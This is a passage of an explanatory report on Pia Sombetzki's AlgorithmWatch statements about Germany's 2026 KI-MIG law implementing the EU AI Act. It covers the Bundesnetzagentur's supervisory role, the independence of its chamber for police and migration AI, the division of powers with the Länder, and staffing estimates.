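# Pia Sombetzki on Germany's choice of national authorities to supervise the EU AI Act

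## What did the AI Act require of Germany, and which authorities did Germany choose?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all member states, but each state must choose the authorities that supervise it. Germany chose its authorities in an act of 22 July 2026 on AI market surveillance and innovation promotion (KI-MIG). The default supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which also regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways.

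Pia Sombetzki commented on two versions of this law for AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that researches, campaigns and lobbies on the social effects of AI and automated decision-making. Sombetzki (2025), *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* ("The national implementation of the European AI Regulation"), is a response dated 9 October 2025 to a draft from the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation. Sombetzki (2026), which has the same title, is expert evidence dated 18 March 2026 for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee. Large parts of the two texts are identical.

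### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on systems that pose greater risks. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places.

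The AI Act allows high-risk AI systems but subjects them to strict duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU safety law or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate most of the remaining systems.

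Many of the duties depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, summarises providers as those that develop AI systems and deployers as those that use them. A company that builds software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer who buys and uses it is a deployer. Sombetzki notes that most of the AI Act's provisions concern technical matters and mainly address providers. A police force or immigration office that buys a system from a company is a deployer and has its own duties.

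Two kinds of authority oversee these rules. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the law, and can order corrections or impose penalties. The KI-MIG, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), gives such authorities the investigative powers of EU product-safety law. Their officials may enter premises during normal business hours and carry out some checks remotely through programming interfaces. A notifying authority does not inspect AI systems itself, but approves and monitors conformity assessment bodies, the testing organisations that examine certain products and systems before they reach the market.

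### Article 70 and the missed deadline

Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The current wording, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces in *Article 70*, also requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Member states must give them enough money, equipment and permanent staff, and the staff must have expertise in AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. One market surveillance authority must serve as the single point of contact for the whole regulation.

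Article 70 gave member states until 2 August 2025 to publish how people can contact the authorities and to send the Commission a first report on the authorities' resources. It sets no date for designating them. But the AI Act's governance chapter, which contains Article 70, began to apply that day, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and a state cannot publish contact details for authorities it has not chosen. The federal government (Bundesregierung) likewise wrote in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), that member states had to name their authorities and finish the implementing legislation by 2 August 2025. The bill reached the Bundestag seven months after that date.

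The AI Act's first eight bans have applied since February 2025. In October 2025, Sombetzki argued that the delay left Germany unable to enforce them effectively, because it lacked the supervisory structure to do things like take complaints from citizens. The March 2026 evidence repeats this point word for word. Under Article 85 of the Act, people can complain about violations to a market surveillance authority, but Germany had not yet settled by law which authority would take general complaints about banned AI.

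The argument holds, with two qualifications. Companies and public bodies had to obey the bans from the first day, whether or not an authority was ready to enforce them. The first six months of the gap resulted from the EU's timetable, because the chapters on governance and penalties only began to apply in August 2025. Germany's delay accounts for the remaining period of almost a year before the KI-MIG took effect.

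During that time the Bundesnetzagentur was already preparing for the role. An earlier version of its web page *Single point of contact* listed the tasks it expected to have as contact point, "unless decided otherwise by the new federal government" or by parliament. This plan was provisional and did not give the agency statutory power to investigate or fine.

Late national supervision also had consequences at EU level. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the digital omnibus on AI. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and the member states' governance and conformity assessment frameworks were late. The recital does not single out Germany.

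### From the first draft to the law

Work on a German law had begun well before the deadline. By early 2025, a draft was in circulation from the economics and justice ministries of the time, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz and the Bundesministerium der Justiz. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* had the short title KI-Marktüberwachungsgesetz (AI Market Surveillance Act, or KIMÜG). It is undated, but its staffing plan assumes that the law would take effect during 2025. The draft still had blanks for other agencies' costs.

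Like the KI-MIG, the early draft made the Bundesnetzagentur the default supervisor and single contact point, and provided for a coordination centre and a special chamber for sensitive state uses of AI. But it also made the Bundesnetzagentur the default notifying authority, a role that the KI-MIG gives to others, and required the agency to act independently and impartially in all its AI Act tasks. The KI-MIG has an independence clause only for the chamber. For the rest of the agency's AI work, the obligation follows from Article 70 of the AI Act, which applies without any German provision.

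After the change of government, the new digital ministry took over the project. The bill became law a little over ten months later.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation | Ministry draft of the KI-MIG |
| 9 October 2025 | Sombetzki, for AlgorithmWatch | Statement on the ministry draft |
| 13 February 2026 | Federal government | Sends its bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder (state) governments, as particularly urgent |
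| 9 March 2026 | Federal government | Sends the bill to the Bundestag as paper 21/4594 |
| 23 March 2026 | Bundestag digital committee | Public hearing, with Sombetzki among the experts |
| 10 June 2026 | Bundestag digital committee | Vote on the bill |
| 11 June 2026 | Bundestag | Adopts the law |
| 10 July 2026 | Bundesrat | Considers the adopted law |
| 22 July 2026 | Federal president | Signs the law |
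| 28 July 2026 | Federal Law Gazette | Publication as No. 223 |
| 29 July 2026 | | Entry into force, the day after publication |

### Which duties apply now

The KI-MIG took effect four days before 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. By then, the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the digital omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for the purposes listed in Annex III, including employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research.

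The omnibus left the other dates largely unchanged. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the omnibus did not suspend the existing bans or the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, but some providers of systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to meet one of them if their systems were already on the market in August. The ninth ban, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect the same day in December.

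Germany's new supervisors therefore began work with fewer rules to enforce than the drafters of the KI-MIG had planned for. They can now act against banned practices, including banned uses by the police. The detailed duties for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts, the area that worries Sombetzki most, start sixteen months after the KI-MIG took effect.

### The Bundesnetzagentur and the other supervisors

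Under § 2(1) of the KI-MIG, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority for the AI Act unless that law provides otherwise. It is therefore normally responsible for an employer's software for screening applicants, or a banned practice in an ordinary private company. As part of its promotional tasks, the agency also advises small companies, start-ups and public bodies on the AI Act, takes part in technical standard-setting, and must run at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which developers can test AI systems.

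For AI in products, § 2(2) relies on existing authorities. The authorities that check medical devices or radio equipment under EU product law also check the AI connected with them. The advantage is that manufacturers deal with an authority that knows their product. The disadvantage is that there are more AI supervisors, since many of these authorities belong to the Länder, Germany's 16 federal states.

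Under § 2(3), the financial regulator BaFin supervises an AI system if a company under BaFin's supervision provides or uses it and the system is directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The list of companies has 25 entries, including banks, insurers, pension funds and crypto-asset service providers. BaFin is responsible even for banks whose general supervisor is the European Central Bank. Because both conditions must hold, one bank can have two AI supervisors. BaFin would supervise the bank's credit-scoring model, while the Bundesnetzagentur would seem to be responsible for its software for sorting job applications, since hiring is not a regulated financial activity.

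Where another body supervises a financial institution, § 2(4) makes that body the AI supervisor as well. The Bundestag added an exception, which was not in the government bill, for certain businesses under trade law, such as insurance intermediaries. The general rule applies to them, so they come under the Bundesnetzagentur.

There are further exceptions for public bodies of the Länder, federal tax offices and the media, and for sensitive state uses of AI, which the three-member chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur supervises.

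The notifying authorities in § 3 are assigned on the same principle as product supervision. Authorities that already approve testing bodies under EU product law also do so for AI in those products, except that the Länder choose the authority for cableways. For the biometric systems in Annex III, the notifying authority will be the one that Germany names under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Until Germany names it, the Federal Office for Information Security fills the role. When a notifying authority approves a testing body, it informs the Commission and the other member states, and the approval takes effect only if none of them objects.

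### What Sombetzki welcomed

Sombetzki supported the part of the design that connects the many authorities involved. Both statements call it positive that the law would create a central, coordinating contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur. Under § 6 of the KI-MIG, the other authorities must give the agency their contact details and report changes without delay. The agency publishes the electronic addresses, passes the list of authorities to the Commission, and forwards enquiries from the public, the Commission's AI Office and other member states to the right German body. Most official reports under the AI Act also go through the agency, but the digital ministry sends the regular report on the authorities' own money and staff.

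Sombetzki also welcomed the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur under § 5. The centre gives other AI supervisors expert help with complex decisions when they ask, and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in several fields. It has no power under § 5 to instruct the other authorities, so its influence will depend on their cooperation. Sombetzki described coordination among so many bodies as a complex task. In the long run, Sombetzki would favour a supervisory system that pools resources to enforce most of the EU's digital laws together.

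Sombetzki supports a strong central agency and does not reject the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur altogether, but this support became more guarded. In October 2025 Sombetzki concluded that the ministry draft offered a first framework ("erstes Grundgerüst") for effective supervision. In the conclusion of March 2026, Sombetzki did not repeat that phrase and criticised the government bill for still placing the supervision of sensitive state uses of AI in the chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur.

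## Why does Sombetzki want data protection authorities to supervise AI used by police, border agencies and courts?

At the top of both statements, Sombetzki demanded that an independent and competent body supervise the state's use of high-risk AI in sensitive areas. Sombetzki did not specify the body in the October 2025 summary, but in March 2026 named the data protection authorities, the independent federal and state bodies that enforce data protection law in Germany. The KI-MIG instead assigns supervision of federal bodies in these areas to the chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur.

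### How the chamber works

Under § 2(5) of the KI-MIG, the chamber supervises high-risk AI systems in three areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act: law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Examples include software that assesses the reliability of evidence or helps officials examine asylum applications. The chamber also supervises high-risk biometric systems that authorities use in these areas. The Länder run most police forces and courts and choose the supervisors of their own public bodies, so the chamber will mainly deal with federal bodies such as the Federal Police and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees.

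According to § 4, as printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur chairs the chamber, and the agency's vice-presidents are the other two members. They decide by simple majority. The chair's vote breaks ties, which can only occur when a member is absent or abstains. The chamber has its own office and can draw on the agency's staff and money. Employees answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it.

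The chamber acts with complete independence under § 4(3) and may neither seek nor accept instructions. The federal government's bill says it also considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department within it. After weighing the legal requirements against practicality, the government chose a panel modelled on the ruling chambers that already decide regulatory cases at the Bundesnetzagentur. The new chamber handles cases from start to finish, so it can open investigations on its own initiative.

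By 31 March each year, the chamber must send the Bundestag a report on the previous year, starting with 2026. The federal government saw a tension between complete independence and democratic accountability, and intended the report as a form of parliamentary control.

Under § 4(5), the chamber cannot review whether individual decisions to use remote biometric identification met the legal conditions. The Bundesregierung reasoned that courts can already review these decisions and that a second review could lead to contradictory results. The chamber can check that the police documented a search, but not whether the investigative measure was lawful.

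### Sombetzki's argument

Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers AI used by police, border agencies and courts, and Sombetzki reads it as giving supervision of these systems, in principle, to data protection authorities. Sombetzki infers from this that independence and expertise in data protection and fundamental rights are especially important for supervising them.

The bill described the chamber as independent, but Sombetzki objected that it did not specify how to secure this independence. The Bundesnetzagentur's advisory council proposes candidates for president and vice-president, and the federal government makes the final decision, so the government chooses the people who inspect its own police and migration authorities.

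Sombetzki contrasts them with the federal commissioner for data protection and freedom of information (BfDI). The Bundestag elects the commissioner, who heads a supreme federal authority, is bound only by the law and has a separate section in the federal budget. The commissioner must also have qualifications and experience in data protection.

Sombetzki also doubted that the chamber's members would have the necessary expertise. The agency's three leaders divide its subjects among themselves, and one vice-president was responsible only for energy. That person has an equal vote in the chamber, even though a case may concern police software. Germany's Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, which implements the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, requires the head of the coordinating office for digital services to have relevant qualifications and experience, and to know the legal framework. The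 KI-MIG sets no comparable requirement for the chamber.

Sombetzki's conclusion is less clear than the argument. The March 2026 summary calls for the data protection authorities to supervise these uses of AI, but the detailed section asks lawmakers to specify how they will secure independence and how supervisors can draw on those authorities' expertise. A chamber with stronger safeguards and a duty to consult the data protection authorities might meet the second request, but it would not meet the first.

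### What EU law allows

Article 74(8) of the AI Act lets member states designate either data protection authorities or any other authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's law on data protection in policing and criminal justice. It mentions data protection authorities first but does not rank the two options. Sombetzki is right that EU lawmakers took the independence of data protection authorities as their model, but Germany could lawfully choose another body that meets the same conditions.

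The Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, read "any other authority" much more narrowly in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). It argued that the phrase means a separate body that already enforces the directive in some member states. It relied on recital 159 of the AI Act, which mentions powers that the directive has given to the market surveillance authorities. On this reading, the Bundesnetzagentur could not qualify.

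The wording of Article 74(8) makes this reading hard to accept. The article's first option already includes the authorities responsible under the directive, so the second option would have almost no purpose. A recital can help to interpret a law but cannot override its text. The conference also had a stake in the outcome because it wanted the task for its own members.

The case against the chamber therefore depends mainly on whether it meets the directive's conditions.

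| Condition | What the directive requires | What German law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Members are free from outside influence and neither seek nor take instructions | § 4(3) of the KI-MIG contains the same rule |
| Appointment | Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints members in a transparent procedure | The government selects the agency's leaders and the Federal President appoints them |
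| Expertise | Members have suitable qualifications and experience, especially in data protection, and the law states the requirements | § 4 sets no requirements |
| Staff | The authority chooses and has its own staff, who answer only to its members | The chamber uses the agency's staff, who answer only to its members during this work |
| Budget | The authority has a separate, public annual budget | The chamber uses the agency's money |

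Government appointment alone does not breach the directive, because Article 43 expressly allows it. The federal government pointed out that the Federal President, as head of state, formally appoints the Bundesnetzagentur's leaders, and that the act establishing the agency also regulates their terms of office and reappointment. Election by the Bundestag gives the federal commissioner stronger democratic backing, but the directive does not require it.

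The chamber also formally meets the condition on instructions, but its members have a double role. The bill puts part of the Bundesnetzagentur under the supervision of the digital ministry. The agency's leaders may have to follow the ministry in that work and disregard its wishes when they sit as the chamber. The Bundesregierung considered it harmless to place an independent body inside an existing agency, provided nobody can instruct or supervise it. That condition deals with formal orders but offers less protection against informal pressure.

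The staffing arrangement partly meets the directive. Employees answer only to the chamber's members while working for the chamber, but they belong to the agency's staff and may return to ordinary duties. Since the members also run the agency, they can probably decide whom to assign.

The lack of expertise requirements is a more serious problem. Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) reviewed the ministry draft in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, written for the Weizenbaum Institute, which researches the digital transformation of society. They noted that Article 43 requires every member to have the necessary qualifications and that Article 44 requires the law to define them. They found no such rules in the act establishing the Bundesnetzagentur, and § 4 of the KI-MIG adds none. Even if all three leaders were well qualified,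 the legal requirement would still be missing. Braun and colleagues suggested modelling the rules on the qualifications that German law already requires of the federal commissioner.

The budget is the chamber's weakest point. Article 42(6) of the directive requires a separate budget, but § 4 only gives the chamber access to the agency's funds. The German government planned to cover the agency's extra costs from the digital ministry's section of the federal budget. The directive allows an authority's budget to form part of the national budget, so a separate, public budget line for the chamber might be enough, but § 4 does not require one.

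Braun and colleagues also questioned whether a committee inside an agency is an "authority" at all. The German government wanted to interpret the term broadly, but they doubted that EU lawmakers had this arrangement in mind. Article 74(8) does not settle the question. They also objected that the chamber would not take part in European cooperation under the directive. This objection seems weaker, because the chamber enforces the AI Act, not the directive.

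The missing budget and qualification rules are stronger legal grounds against the chamber than Sombetzki's point about government appointment. Sombetzki raised budget and qualifications by comparing the chamber with the federal commissioner and the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz. Those comparisons show that Germany could have designed a better supervisor, but a critic has to rely on the directive to show that the chamber is unlawful.

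### Do data protection authorities have the right experience?

The German government wanted to keep the task at the Bundesnetzagentur. It expected a split to cause disputes over responsibility, leave companies and public bodies with different contact points, and make authorities compete for scarce AI specialists. It also feared conflicting interpretations, because data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and, in its view, have no experience of product regulation. It saw uniform market rules and legal certainty as the AI Act's main aims, alongside the protection of fundamental rights.

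The federal commissioner (BfDI) rejected this description in the *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), written for the same hearing as Sombetzki's evidence. The commissioner called it a problematic generalisation and said fundamental rights are an integral part of trustworthy AI regulation. The commissioner added that the AI Act uses the high independence of data protection authorities as its benchmark for particularly sensitive systems.

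This reply gave no examples of experience with product regulation. The commissioner wanted binding rules on cooperation, under which data protection authorities would write guidelines for market surveillance authorities and take part in complex cases, but did not ask to take over the chamber's task. Sombetzki's summary went further than the commissioner's statement on this point.

The Datenschutzkonferenz demanded the task, arguing that this would serve the government's own aim of avoiding duplicate structures. Data protection authorities already supervise how the police process personal data, and they keep this role under the KI-MIG. A federal police system that processes personal data can therefore be subject to both the federal commissioner for data protection and the chamber for the AI Act. Giving the commissioner both roles would avoid this duplication.

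This convincingly answers the argument about split responsibilities, at least for federal authorities. The argument for uniform interpretation is also weaker than it was under the ministry draft. That draft made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for AI used by Länder bodies, but under the government bill and the KI-MIG, the Länder choose who supervises these bodies. Several authorities will therefore interpret the rules for police AI in any case.

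The government's point about product regulation has some merit. The commissioner and the Datenschutzkonferenz describe the AI Act as product-safety law, and checking a provider's technical documentation differs from checking whether the police may process someone's data. Braun and colleagues replied that the federal commissioner also supervises companies' data processing, including their procedures. They considered fundamental rights more important than innovation in the areas Article 74(8) covers, and would have preferred the commissioner even if the chamber met every legal condition.

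Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, discussed the ministry draft at a Science Media Center press briefing before the government published its bill. Hacker said the chamber might breach EU law and that Germany was something of an exception, since many member states were giving these areas to data protection authorities. Hacker argued that supervising police and prosecutors is less about bringing products to market than about checking how authorities use them. Hacker also said the AI Act requires member states to choose data protection authorities, but Article 74(8) allows a second option.

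Hacker nevertheless understood why the digital ministry wanted a single agency. France can give the work to one central data protection authority, while Germany has a federal commissioner and, by Hacker's count, 17 state authorities. At the same briefing, Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna, defended the AI Act's product-safety approach as workable, although AI also creates risks to fundamental rights. Her argument supports the view that experience of product regulation is useful, but it does not establish who should supervise the police.

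Industry's wishes support the chamber only indirectly. In its reply of 1 April 2026 to the Bundesrat, the Bundesregierung (2026) wrote that the affected sectors had widely asked to keep their familiar authorities as single contact points for AI. This request concerned the supervision of companies, but the chamber mainly inspects how public authorities use AI, so the request carries less weight there.

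### The Bundesrat's warning and the government's reply

On 27 March 2026, four days after the Bundestag hearing, the Bundesrat asked for another check of whether the chamber was compatible with EU law. It wanted to know whether Germany could involve data protection authorities in the chamber and comply with Articles 41 to 44 of the directive. It aimed to avoid infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. The Bundesrat believed that a panel of Bundesnetzagentur members might not meet the conditions, but did not say which ones.

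The German government replied in three sentences that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that the solution did not violate EU law, and that the completely independent chamber met the requirements of Articles 41 to 44. It did not go through the articles one by one. The bill had given some reasons, including the appointment by the Federal President and the ban on instructions, but its explanation of § 4 does not address the separate budget or why the law needs no rules on members' qualifications.

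The issue could also reach the Court of Justice through a German case. A company that received an order from the chamber could argue that Germany had not validly designated its supervisor, and the German court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The government had wanted to give companies legal certainty by choosing the Bundesnetzagentur, but Hacker had warned that they would lack clarity if Germany implemented the AI Act contrary to EU law.

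### An example from migration

The federal cabinet adopted a migration administration bill on 29 July 2026. If an authority working under this bill used AI to help assess applications, and the system counted as high-risk under the migration section of Annex III, the supervisor would depend on which authority used it.

If the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees used the system to prepare asylum decisions, the chamber would supervise it under the AI Act, while the federal commissioner would remain responsible for data protection. Under the government's bill for the KI-MIG, the ministry in charge of a federal body could normally comment before a market surveillance authority took measures against that body, but it could not veto them. Under Sombetzki's proposal, the federal commissioner would be responsible for both the AI Act and data protection.

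If a local immigration office used the same software to decide on residence permits, its Land would choose the supervisor, because these offices belong to the Länder. The federal government pointed out that the Länder must also meet the independence requirements of Article 74(8). A Land could follow Sombetzki's proposal for its own offices by choosing its data protection authority.

Under § 2(5), the chamber is responsible only for high-risk systems. If the Federal Office's software did not count as high-risk, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise it as part of its ordinary work, without the special guarantee of independence in § 4(3).

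## Who handles which case or complaint, and do the authorities have enough staff?

In Germany, which authority supervises an AI system often depends on who uses it as well as what it does. The KI-MIG, in § 2(6) to (8), limits or removes the Bundesnetzagentur's responsibility for public bodies of the Länder, federal tax authorities and the media.

### How the law divides the cases

Under § 2(6), each Land chooses the supervisor of its own public bodies, whether they use an AI system or put one on the market. The rule also covers municipalities. The Bundesrat considered this field far larger than the federal one. It includes local tax offices, which belong to the Länder.

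Under § 2(7), if the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act in its tax work, the agency needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. The agency can set the ministry a reasonable deadline. If they have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry.

According to the government bill, market surveillance must not breach tax secrecy or interfere with the work of the tax authorities. That may justify consulting the Finance Ministry, but § 2(7) lets the ministry take over a case by withholding its agreement. The ministry heads the federal tax administration, so it can take over cases against authorities below it. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that supervisors be independent and impartial, and § 2(7) contains no safeguard against the conflict of interest.

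Under § 2(8), who supervises a media company's AI system depends on the system's purpose. Authorities chosen under Land law supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. The Bundesnetzagentur would supervise a private broadcaster's software for sorting job applications, because it serves neither purpose. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, follows its own supervisory rules.

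| Case | Supervisor | Complaint sent to the Bundesnetzagentur | Can the supervisor impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private recruiter ranks applicants with AI | Bundesnetzagentur | The agency keeps it | Yes |
| A Land police force searches video with facial recognition | Authority chosen by the Land | The agency passes it on | No |
| A federal tax office selects cases for checks with AI | Bundesnetzagentur, with the Finance Ministry's agreement for enforcement | The agency keeps it unless the case passes to the ministry | No |
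| A private broadcaster produces news reports with AI | Authority chosen under Land law | The agency passes it on | Yes |

The last column reflects § 17(2), which rules out fines against federal and Länder public bodies, even for banned practices. The AI Act lets member states make this choice. Supervisors can still order a public body to correct a system, but if it does not comply, they cannot fine it as they could a company.

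### Should one authority supervise everything?

Sombetzki noted in March 2026 that the government bill did not change the responsibilities of the Länder, and did not object. Sombetzki was more concerned about the workload of the Bundesnetzagentur, which would have to enforce the AI Act, take part in EU-wide bodies and coordinate many German authorities at the same time.

In its opinion of 27 March 2026, which the Bundesregierung sent to the Bundestag with its reply, the Bundesrat objected to the division itself and warned that supervision of high-risk AI would be split among many Länder authorities. They might interpret the same rules differently, examine the same system several times and compete for scarce specialists. The Bundesrat was particularly worried that slow coordination over police software could endanger public security.

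For example, the Länder develop tax software jointly. One Land programs a tool and all of them use it, so under § 2(6) up to 16 authorities could assess the same tool. The Bundesrat proposed that the supervisor in the Land that developed the tool should decide for all of them, as long as the others did not change the regulated functions. The federal government promised to consider this, but the enacted § 2 contains no such rule.

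The Bundesrat also wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, and to enforce the bans in those sectors. For public bodies, it proposed letting the Länder transfer supervision to a federal authority by state treaty, a formal agreement between the federation and one or more Länder. It cited an agreement of 4 December 2025 in which the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had named the AI Act as a suitable area for pooling work.

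The federal government gave different reasons for refusing central supervision of products and of public bodies. For products, it argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or medical device that contains it, so one authority should assess both. This is a good reason to keep product supervisors, but it does not apply to standalone software that a police force or municipal office uses.

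The government saw serious constitutional objections to a federal authority supervising how public bodies of the Länder use AI. It therefore rejected a request to delay § 2(6) by at least a year so that the Länder could prepare, because the Bundesnetzagentur would have been responsible in the meantime. The ministry draft of September 2025 had still assigned this supervision to the agency. The Bundesrat suggested that a constitutional amendment might be useful.

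The bill also raised the practical objection that creating a single authority by state treaty would take too long to meet the EU deadline, but by then the deadline had already passed. A treaty would have caused further delay, but that did not justify omitting it from the law as an option for later. The government told the Bundesrat that it was considering the treaty proposal, but § 2(6) does not mention a treaty.

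### What the federal-state committee can do

In June 2026, the coalition's CDU/CSU and SPD groups in the Bundestag responded to the risk of conflicting decisions with an amendment to § 5. It allows the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to set up a federal-state committee on artificial intelligence. The members are to include the Bundesnetzagentur, product and financial supervisors, and the authorities that the Länder choose for their public bodies and the media.

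According to the report of the Bundestag's digital committee, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), members of the centre's committee should use real cases to work towards uniform enforcement. Their exchange is not binding. The report is written as if the centre will set up this committee, but under § 5 the centre only "can" do so. The coalition's amendment also lets the centre offer training and general recommendations for inspections on its own initiative, in addition to its help on request.

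The committee could help supervisors notice early that they disagree about the same product, but it cannot settle the disagreement. The federal government had told the Bundesrat that the centre may only advise Länder authorities, because the constitution forbids mixed administration, in which federal and Länder authorities share decisions without a constitutional basis. Two Länder could therefore still reach opposite conclusions about the same police software.

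### The dispute over posts

Sombetzki warned lawmakers against budgeting too tightly for the Bundesnetzagentur. According to the March evidence, an August 2025 version of the draft provided for 99.7 posts and €9.79 million a year in direct staff costs for specialist tasks. The ministry draft of 11 September contained no breakdown. The government bill provided for 33.2 posts and €3.678 million, which is two thirds fewer posts and about 62% less money than in the August version.

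The two lower figures match the bill, but 33.2 covers only specialist staff, such as those who inspect systems or handle complaints. The bill adds 9.8 posts for support work such as personnel, IT management and procurement, for a total of 43. The higher figures come from Sombetzki, who does not say whether the 99.7 posts included support staff. If they did, they should be compared with the 43, and the cut is 57 per cent.

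The bill's section on costs does not mention the August figures or explain the reduction. The agency lost one large task between the ministry draft and the bill, when supervision of Länder bodies moved to the Länder. This would reduce its workload, but the bill does not connect the two changes, so it is unclear how much of the reduction is due to the lost task.

The Bundestag's amendments raised the staffing estimate slightly. The budget committee's report of 10 June, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), put the need at 45 posts, of which 35.2 are specialist and 9.8 are support.

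| | August 2025 version, according to Sombetzki | Government bill, March 2026 | Budget committee, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts at the Bundesnetzagentur | 99.7 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Support posts at the Bundesnetzagentur | Not stated | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Direct staff costs for specialist tasks, per year | €9.79 million | €3.678 million | €3.889 million |
| Cost to federal authorities, per year | Not stated | €15.898 million | €16.271 million |
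| Cost to Länder and municipalities, per year | Not stated | €33.099 million | €33.099 million |

These are estimates of need. The federal government left the details of posts and funding to future budgets, so the KI-MIG does not guarantee the 45 posts.

Besides the posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, the budget committee's report lists another 26 at the Federal Office for Information Security, the security authorities' central IT office and the federal occupational safety institute. The Bundesnetzagentur would also have €6.5 million a year in running costs for things like IT and the regulatory sandbox. Under the bill, the coordination centre was expected to hire outside experts, because its own staff would often have broad knowledge but lack expertise in particular areas of AI.

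Whether 45 posts are enough depends on the number of cases, which nobody knows yet. The agency has to inspect companies, run the chamber, answer other authorities, process complaints and operate a sandbox. Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, so the agency has some time to build up. Sombetzki's figures show that the government sharply reduced an earlier plan, but not that the earlier plan was right.

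The National Regulatory Control Council (Nationaler Normenkontrollrat), which checks the cost estimates in federal bills, found the estimation method sound but the figures especially uncertain. It asked the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon. State Secretary Markus Richter (2026) forwarded the council's opinion, dated 9 February 2026, to the Chancellery.

The political groups in the Bundestag disagreed about staffing. The Greens called in a motion for enough posts and for the agency to fill them promptly once the law took effect, but the digital committee rejected it. The AfD criticised the 43 posts and the total yearly cost of €49 million as excessive bureaucracy.

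Under § 19, the federal government must complete a first evaluation of the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. By then the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III will have applied for only about eight weeks, so the evaluation can show how well the authorities work together but will contain little evidence on whether they can handle high-risk cases. A second evaluation, due by July 2029, must take account of the authorities' own assessments of their money, equipment and staff.

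### Who pays in the Länder?

About two thirds of the expected yearly cost falls on the Länder and their municipalities. The Control Council's opinion attributes €26.8 million of this to market surveillance, €5.9 million to reporting and cooperation between authorities, and about €300,000 to supervising tests of high-risk systems. The government expected one-off costs of only €28,000 for all Länder together, an average of €1,750 each.

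The Bundesrat called the one-off figure unrealistic because the Länder would have to recruit staff and adapt their IT. It also objected that the federal government's surveys in October 2025 and January 2026 had left too little time for reliable estimates. The federal government replied that it had extrapolated from the answers of the Länder it surveyed, which accounted for 76.5 per cent of all market surveillance by the Länder.

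This reply is more convincing for products than for public bodies. Länder authorities already inspect machines and toys, so their present workload gives some idea of what adding AI would cost. But supervising how police forces, schools and municipal offices use AI is a new task. Its cost is hard to estimate from the share of existing inspections that the survey covered, and the Control Council's summary does not show the task separately.

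The Bundesrat wanted the federation to pay for the new work. The federal government refused because under the constitution the federation and the Länder each generally pay for their own tasks. A poorer Land may therefore have fewer people to supervise its police than a richer one, although the same EU rules apply in both.

### What happens to a complaint

People who complain under Article 85 of the AI Act do not need to know which authority is responsible, because under § 8 of the KI-MIG they can send the complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur as the central complaints office.

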